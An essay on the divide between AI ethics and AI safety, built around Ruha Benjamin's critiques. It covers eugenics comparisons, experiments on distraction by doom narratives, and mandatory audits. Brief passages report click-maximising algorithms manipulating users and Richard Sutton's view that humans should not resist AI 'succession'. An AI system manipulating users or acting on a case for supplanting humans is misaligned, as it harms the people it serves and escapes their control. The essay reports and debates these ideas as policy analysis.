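Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety* describes how AI safety work could protect a company even if everyone doing it is sincere. It compares this work with criminal justice reform in the United States, where many reformers, unable to challenge punishment by the state, could only check how fairly officials searched, arrested and jailed each person. Critics of AI could end up in the same position, auditing systems one by one without questioning the companies' right to take people's data and labour.

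Safety work can also require a company to hold back, at least for a time. After Florida's September filing, an OpenAI spokesman said that the company had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. Swenson reports that some chief executives now support slowing down so that safety measures can catch up.

But OpenAI decides when its pause ends, and it described the pause while a state was asking a judge for something stricter. A better test of the companies' sincerity is whether they support rules that outsiders enforce and that cost them money. OpenAI failed that test on SB 1047. Anthropic did somewhat better. It pushed to weaken the state's power to enforce the bill before any harm had occurred, then said that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

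Even a real slowdown could suit the companies already in front. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over AI Slowdown Pact* (Tanaka, 2026) reports that in September 2026 four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow AI progress at customers' expense. Within two months, the same companies faced both this lawsuit and one accusing them of going too fast. The accusation of collusion may fail, but its logic is sound, because if the leaders all slow down together, none of them loses its place. Benjamin's premise contains two claims, that the elite carries on as before and that it keeps its power, and a pause can refute the first without refuting the second.

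### The eugenic imagination

Benjamin called her first Tanner Lecture "Who Owns the Future? The Artificial Intelligentsia & the New Eugenics". Eugenics was the movement to improve humanity by controlling who had children, and in the twentieth century American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in its name. Benjamin is criticising the ranking of people, which she calls the eugenic imagination, and isn't accusing anyone in Silicon Valley of planning sterilisations. In the lecture's abstract, she describes a future in which intelligence is "quantified, fixed, and ranked" and the weak must be sacrificed so that the strong survive.

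Her childhood best illustrates what she means. At 15 she moved with her family to the Marshall Islands, where they lived among American military families on Kwajalein, with its golf courses and perfect lawns. People called nearby Ebeye the ghetto of the Pacific. According to Ong's report, she told her Singapore audience, "These aren't parallel universes," and added, "One requires the other."

Benjamin sees the same arrangement in technology billionaires' plans for bunkers and space travel. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Future doesn’t have to be dystopian, says Ruha Benjamin*, she also said that making social decisions by algorithm hurts the same groups that the eugenics movement hurt.

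The term "eugenics" covers too many different things here. Ranking people by a fixed quantity called intelligence is close to what eugenicists did. Building a bunker for yourself is selfish, but it doesn't rank anyone. Many policies also hurt poor and disabled people without resting on any theory of who deserves to live.

Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper, and the philosopher Émile Torres make a more specific case in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance human beings through technology, and longtermists think the far future matters greatly now because so many people may live in it. Gebru and Torres argue that these overlapping movements inspired much of the effort to build AGI and descend from Anglo-American eugenics.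 The claim of descent has some support, since the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society.

Torres, in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, traces both AI's boosters and its doomers to the ideologies in the bundle. Eliezer Yudkowsky fits this account because, as Lawfare notes, he expects a "glorious transhumanist future" if people get AI right and extinction if they get it wrong. Torres credits Benjamin's work as a deep influence, but Gebru and Torres trace particular movements, while Benjamin describes a habit of mind that someone could have without knowing of any of the seven ideologies.

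### Ancestry and truth

An idea's origins don't show that it is false. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" and developed the statistical idea of correlation, which his fellow eugenicist Karl Pearson refined. Researchers who document racial bias in algorithms routinely, and rightly, use correlations.

A theory's disreputable origins are a reason to check what it has inherited from them, but other evidence usually counts more against it. Torres (2025), in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, accuses Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of hiding a transhumanist agenda, but also notes that in 1996 Yudkowsky predicted that computers would overtake humanity in 2021. Yudkowsky also predicted that nanotechnology would kill everyone by 2010. Those failed predictions are relevant to whether his forecasts should be trusted now, while Huxley's presidency of a eugenics society before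 Yudkowsky was born is not.

Gebru and Torres also have an argument that doesn't depend on AGI's intellectual history. Engineers can test a bridge against a stated load, but nobody can specify what to test in a machine that is supposed to do everything. Globaia's summary of their case lists four definitions of AGI from people in the field, and each describes a different machine. The British hacking tests are only a partial answer, because they cover one ability at a time. The lack of a clear standard to test against is a good reason not to build AGI, and Yudkowsky could use this argument as easily as Gebru.

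Longtermists reply that the charge gets their view backwards. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that distance in time, like distance in space, doesn't make a person's life matter less. Eugenicists counted some people for less, and longtermists object to doing so even to people who don't exist yet. The fear of AI also doesn't depend on counting future people. If Amodei is right that there's a one in four chance of things going really badly, then the residents of Ebeye, who don't have bunkers, are in danger along with the billionaires.

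That reply answers the accusation of contempt, but another problem remains. If the far future matters enormously, some people alive today may matter more than others because they affect it more. Nick Beckstead, in a 2013 dissertation that influenced longtermism, concluded from this reasoning that saving a life in a rich country is plausibly much more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. He reasoned that rich countries have more innovation and more productive workers. Defenders can say that he was comparing side effects, not the worth of the people, though that distinction might not comfort someone on Ebeye. MacAskill also insists that concern for the future doesn't justify violating anyone's rights.

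The purest example of ranking by intelligence comes from outside AI safety. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has said that AI could displace humans from existence and that "we should not resist succession", as Lovely reports. Page calls superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution". In this vision, all humans give way to more intelligent AI, and the doomers are among the people trying hardest to prevent that.

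## The claim that talk of doom hides present harms

A common complaint in AI ethics is that warnings of extinction crowd out everything else. Someone can make this complaint while accepting that the people who give the warnings are sincere, and even that they are right. Bender and Hanna (2023), in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, dismissed AI's "imagined potential to wipe out humanity" and argued that the real threat was harms such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software and discrimination in health care. Bender co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper, and Hanna directs research at the institute that Timnit Gebru founded after Google forced her out.

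The argument that talk of the future distracts from the present is older than ChatGPT. Burrell (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future*, finds it in a 2010 book by Paul Dourish and Genevieve Bell, who argued that technologists' fixation on a future just around the corner distracts people from the present and absolves the technologists of responsibility. Dourish and Bell were writing about the promise that sensors and tiny computers would make life easier, not about predictions of doom.

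Benjamin's version of the claim is closer to theirs than to Bender and Hanna's. She put it most clearly in Milan in June 2025, when Hesselbein asked how imagination could unsettle what powerful companies present as natural. She said that some things that ought to be unimaginable, such as homelessness or paying for health care, are so normal that nobody notices them. She thought that "mundane forms of harm can get lost" when all the attention, "the hype and doom", is on AI. People faced "analogue threats" before AI arrived, and technology may now be amplifying them.

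She blames hype as much as doom, and neither of her examples is a harm that AI causes. Her earlier statements are similar. Every Learner Everywhere, an education network, announced a talk in January 2024 in which she would turn from utopian and dystopian stories to the tools already in people's lives. That November, she repeated to Catà Figuls (2024) her complaint about the elite's lopsided imagination, which is about money and belief more than attention. When she spoke of hiding in those years, she usually meant that technology does it, as when she told her University of Rhode Island audience that quick technical fixes were "hiding or papering over" inequality.

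The wider version of her claim is also an objection to AI ethics. If attention to AI hides older harms, attention to biased AI can hide them too. Campaigners might get a benefits office to replace discriminatory software while benefits stay too low to live on. The outcry over A-levels got rid of an algorithm but left the gap between schools in place. One of Benjamin's favourite examples involves no software. Arney (2024) reports that Benjamin showed students in Colorado a park bench whose armrests stop homeless people from lying down.

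### What the argument needs

The argument assumes that attention is limited and that talk of doom takes up a lot of it. It also assumes that present harms would otherwise get that attention, and that they go without a remedy because they lack it.

The total attention that AI gets can grow, even though a newspaper has only so many pages. A reader who worries about extinction may start reading about AI for the first time and come across facial recognition. Without the extinction stories, that reader might read about football instead. Remedying a harm also takes more than attention, since homelessness persists in America even though nearly everyone there has heard of it.

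Stories of doom do have the advantage of being vivid. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 interview study, one expert observed that stories about superintelligence are easy to talk about, which doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there. Researchers can test whether these stories push other worries out of people's minds.

### The headline experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim that talk of doom hides present harms in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The February 2024 experiment had 3,000 participants in the United States, the May experiment had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain, and the June experiment had 4,800, all American. No one took part twice.

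Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read five about AI's immediate harms, another read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in subject. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

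The table shows how the existential-risk headlines affected the ratings. The p-value is the probability of measuring an effect at least this large if the headlines had none. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it upwards because they were testing 69 hypotheses, and some would have looked true by chance.

| Rating | Experiment and scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
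| Capability to cause existential risks | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
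| Impact of immediate harms | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. Only one result suggests that they also distracted people from present harms, a drop of 0.42 in the rated impact of immediate harms in May. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold, and it did not recur in June, when the sample was larger and each person rated every statement instead of one picked at random. By a calculation from the published June figures, a drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. Participants in every group also thought AI was both more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and more likely to do so.

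This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, in which people who read about extinction stop caring about bias. But five headlines are a small dose compared with years of coverage. Rating scales also don't force anyone to choose, because a participant can give both dangers a nine. (Hoes and Gilardi asked for rankings too, and report that present harms stayed on top.)

They also asked how important other social issues were, which is closer to Benjamin's worry about housing and health care. But their article focuses on the AI ratings, so it doesn't settle whether her version of the claim is true.

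### Legislators, funders and newsrooms

The experiments didn't include legislators, funders or editors, the people whose attention is really scarce because they have limited time, money or space to give. No comparable test of these groups seems to exist, so the evidence about them is a handful of cases.

The critics' best example comes from Britain. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias, so a public body with a fixed budget ruled out one set of harms. But the institute's new priorities included fraud and child abuse as well as weapons, so it set bias aside for crime at least as much as for extinction. A House of Lords committee had made a similar choice a year earlier. It called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according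 to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The near-term risks it listed were cyber attacks, terrorist content, disinformation and child sexual exploitation. Legislators who set aside fears of doom therefore don't necessarily give priority to the harms Benjamin cares about.

In the United States, the two sets of concerns have tended to gain and lose political support together. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report safety tests of their most powerful models and told agencies to act against discrimination by algorithms. Benjamin recommended the order to her audience at Bowdoin College the next month, but warned them to look for loopholes. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, Florida used a present harm to children as a way to raise concerns about a future harm.

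Flux's *NYT* criticizes news reports on AI's existential crisis for leaving out the work of Joy Buolamwini, who showed that commercial face-analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women. It doesn't count how many reports leave her work out. A proper test would compare how often newspapers covered wrongful arrests or welfare algorithms before and after the open letters of 2023, relative to their coverage of AI as a whole.

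### Benjamin among the critics

Among critics, Benjamin most resembles Gebru, Meredith Whittaker and Safiya Noble. All four start from people technology already harms and distrust the companies that offer to fix it.

Gebru is the most direct about distraction. In a 2022 essay for *Wired*, she attacked effective altruism for promoting a dangerous brand of AI safety. Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, makes a moral argument. Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes her telling Slate that waiting for a threat that also includes the world's most privileged person implies that threats to everyone else don't matter yet. A survey of what people pay attention to couldn't refute this argument, but it applies only to people who do wait, which excludes anyone who campaigns against both biased policing and runaway AI.

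Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) showed that a Google search for "black girls" had returned pornography. Harriot's *Is A.I. Going to Murder Us?* (2026) introduced a conversation with Noble by asking whether AI is a bigger threat than capitalism, white supremacy or authoritarianism. The answer attributed to her is that we might not have to choose.

Others in this group share Benjamin's rejection of both stories, since KPFA's *Hyping AI* describes Bender and Hanna's 2025 book in much the same terms. They also share her interest in alternatives. Signal is an alternative with many millions of users, and Noble has argued for public search engines. The example Benjamin gave Hendrix was the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project of Gebru's institute in which the people who label data and moderate content research their own working conditions.

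Benjamin is distinctive in treating the shortage of alternatives as a failure of imagination, and in proposing many alternatives that contain no AI. Word in Black's *Can You Imagine Life Without White Supremacy* (2023) recounts that in the TED talk she praised the campaign against "Cop City", a $90 million police training centre in an Atlanta forest. She told Hendrix that the AI worth investing in is "ancestral" intelligence, the practical knowledge that experts dismiss as backward.

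She also applies the attention argument to her own side. She told Hendrix that critics who look only at harms do "half of the work", because whatever you water grows. In Milan she said that naming a thing gives it power, so she has become an evangelist for naming the alternatives. Her newsletter offers "bloomscrolling", stories of people doing justice locally, to balance doomscrolling. This is a more practical answer to scarce attention than asking other people to stop talking about extinction. But its ability to bring about change is limited. Cop City opened in 2025 despite plenty of attention and a great deal of imaginative opposition.

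### Common causes

Some researchers reject the choice between present and future harms because they think both have the same causes. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at Cambridge on the long-term risks of AI, argued in 2019 that dividing the field into near-term and long-term camps was a mistake.

Benjamin discussed an example of present harm in *Science* the same year. American hospitals used software to identify patients who needed extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost, as a stand-in for how ill they were. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software passed over many Black patients who needed help. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

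AI ethics researchers call this racial bias, and AI safety researchers would also recognise it as a misspecified objective, in which a system pursues a measurable substitute for what people want. Misspecified objectives are one of safety researchers' oldest worries about powerful AI. Stuart Russell, who signed both open letters, connects this worry to present harms in *Human Compatible* (2019), where he argues that social media algorithms that maximise clicks have learned to make their users more predictable.

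On the ethics side, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that existential risk can build up gradually. Disinformation, surveillance and economic disruption could each weaken a society until an ordinary shock makes it collapse. On this view, work on present harms is also work on existential risk. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who questioned the companies' spending on safety, also want the safety field to study institutions as well as models.

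One argument for taking the future risks seriously doesn't depend on common causes. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price responds to *Nature*'s editorial telling people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This is a good reason not to ignore AI doom, but it doesn't settle how much money to spend on preventing it.

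The common cause doesn't cover every harm either. Amazon's packing software may do exactly what Amazon wants and still exhaust the worker. A safety researcher who checks whether a system follows its owner's intentions would then find nothing wrong. Benjamin cares most about such cases, where the objective is precise and belongs to someone other than the person harmed.

### How rarely the fields collaborate

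If the causes overlap so much, we might expect safety and ethics researchers to work together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often they do. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers about AI safety or ethics among 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They consulted *Race After Technology*, among other works, for the ethics keywords. They then mapped who had written with whom among people with more than one paper.

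They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. If researchers had picked partners at random from the two groups, the figure would have been about half. A chain of at most five co-author links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with an expected 21.5%.

The divide is real, but the two fields are less separate than the 83.1% figure suggests. More than half of the 4,564 authors on the map had matched keywords from both fields. By the study's definitions, a purely safety author and a purely ethics author could not have co-written a paper, because that paper would have counted towards both their scores. The 83.1% figure must therefore depend on sorting people with mixed records into one field or the other.

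Roytburg and Miller also call the links between the fields fragile, because the best-connected 5% of authors are on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the fields. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most research networks depend on a few well-connected people. Co-authorship also doesn't capture other contact, such as reading and citing each other's work.

They propose joint conferences where safety and ethics researchers both review the papers, and shared tests that require a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat groups fairly. They also want the fields to exchange methods. Safety researchers' tools for looking inside a model could help auditors find discrimination. Ethics researchers know how to consult the people a system affects, and this could help decide what "human values" a safe system should follow.

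Their own account of the policy world is too gloomy. They write that international reports on AI safety have largely neglected bias, but the report they cite, which Yoshua Bengio led, has a section on bias and others on jobs, privacy and market concentration. Its contributors include Nelson and the audit researcher Deborah Raji.

### Mandatory audits

Independent audits are a good place to look for conflict, because both camps have asked for them and lawmakers have written both kinds down.

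New York City has enforced the ethics kind since July 2023. An employer that uses software to screen job applicants must have an outsider check it for bias each year and publish the results. For each racial group and sex, the auditor computes an impact ratio:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

If the software passes 40% of white applicants and 28% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.7. The law requires the employer to publish that number but sets no minimum.

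SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have required safety audits. From 2026, developers of the largest models would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they were following their own plans for preventing catastrophes, such as mass deaths. They would also have had to publish the auditor's report with sensitive parts removed.

A legislature can pass both a law requiring checks on an employer's results and one requiring checks on a developer's precautions. Both laws need auditors who have a legal right to see the system and whom the company can't pick for their leniency. An auditor with access to a model could test whether it discriminates and whether it will help with weapons.

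The demands differ on what should be published. A rejected applicant needs to see the bias figures, but a full account of how testers got a model to help with a weapon would show others how to do the same. Redacting the dangerous pages solves most of this problem, though companies would be tempted to redact the embarrassing ones too. The demands also differ on timing, because an employer can correct unfair software after a complaint, while a safety audit is of little use unless someone can stop the release. Skilled auditors are scarce, so a government that funded only one kind of audit would make the distraction argument true by drawing them away from the other.

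Weakly drafted laws have so far done more damage than rivalry between the camps. New York's law lets employers decide for themselves whether it covers their software. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18.

Benjamin has asked for something like an audit of technology, which would also suit a safety researcher. She pointed out to Catà Figuls that medicines go through trials before they reach patients, while technology companies run their trials on the public. At Bowdoin she recommended the Data Nutrition Project, which puts food-style labels on datasets so that developers can see biases and omissions before they train a model.

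But she also wants more than an audit can deliver. According to the Harvard Gazette, she asked in her Harvard lectures why people should settle for making systems "a little less harmful" when they could imagine a world beyond policing and surveillance. Facial recognition that made equally few mistakes on every race would pass a bias audit, and police could then use it to track everyone accurately. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are in the other camp, object to audits for a similar reason, because they don't believe any inspection could make a superintelligence safe to build. On audits, people in both camps who want to repair AI systems have more in common with each other than with those who think some systems shouldn't exist.
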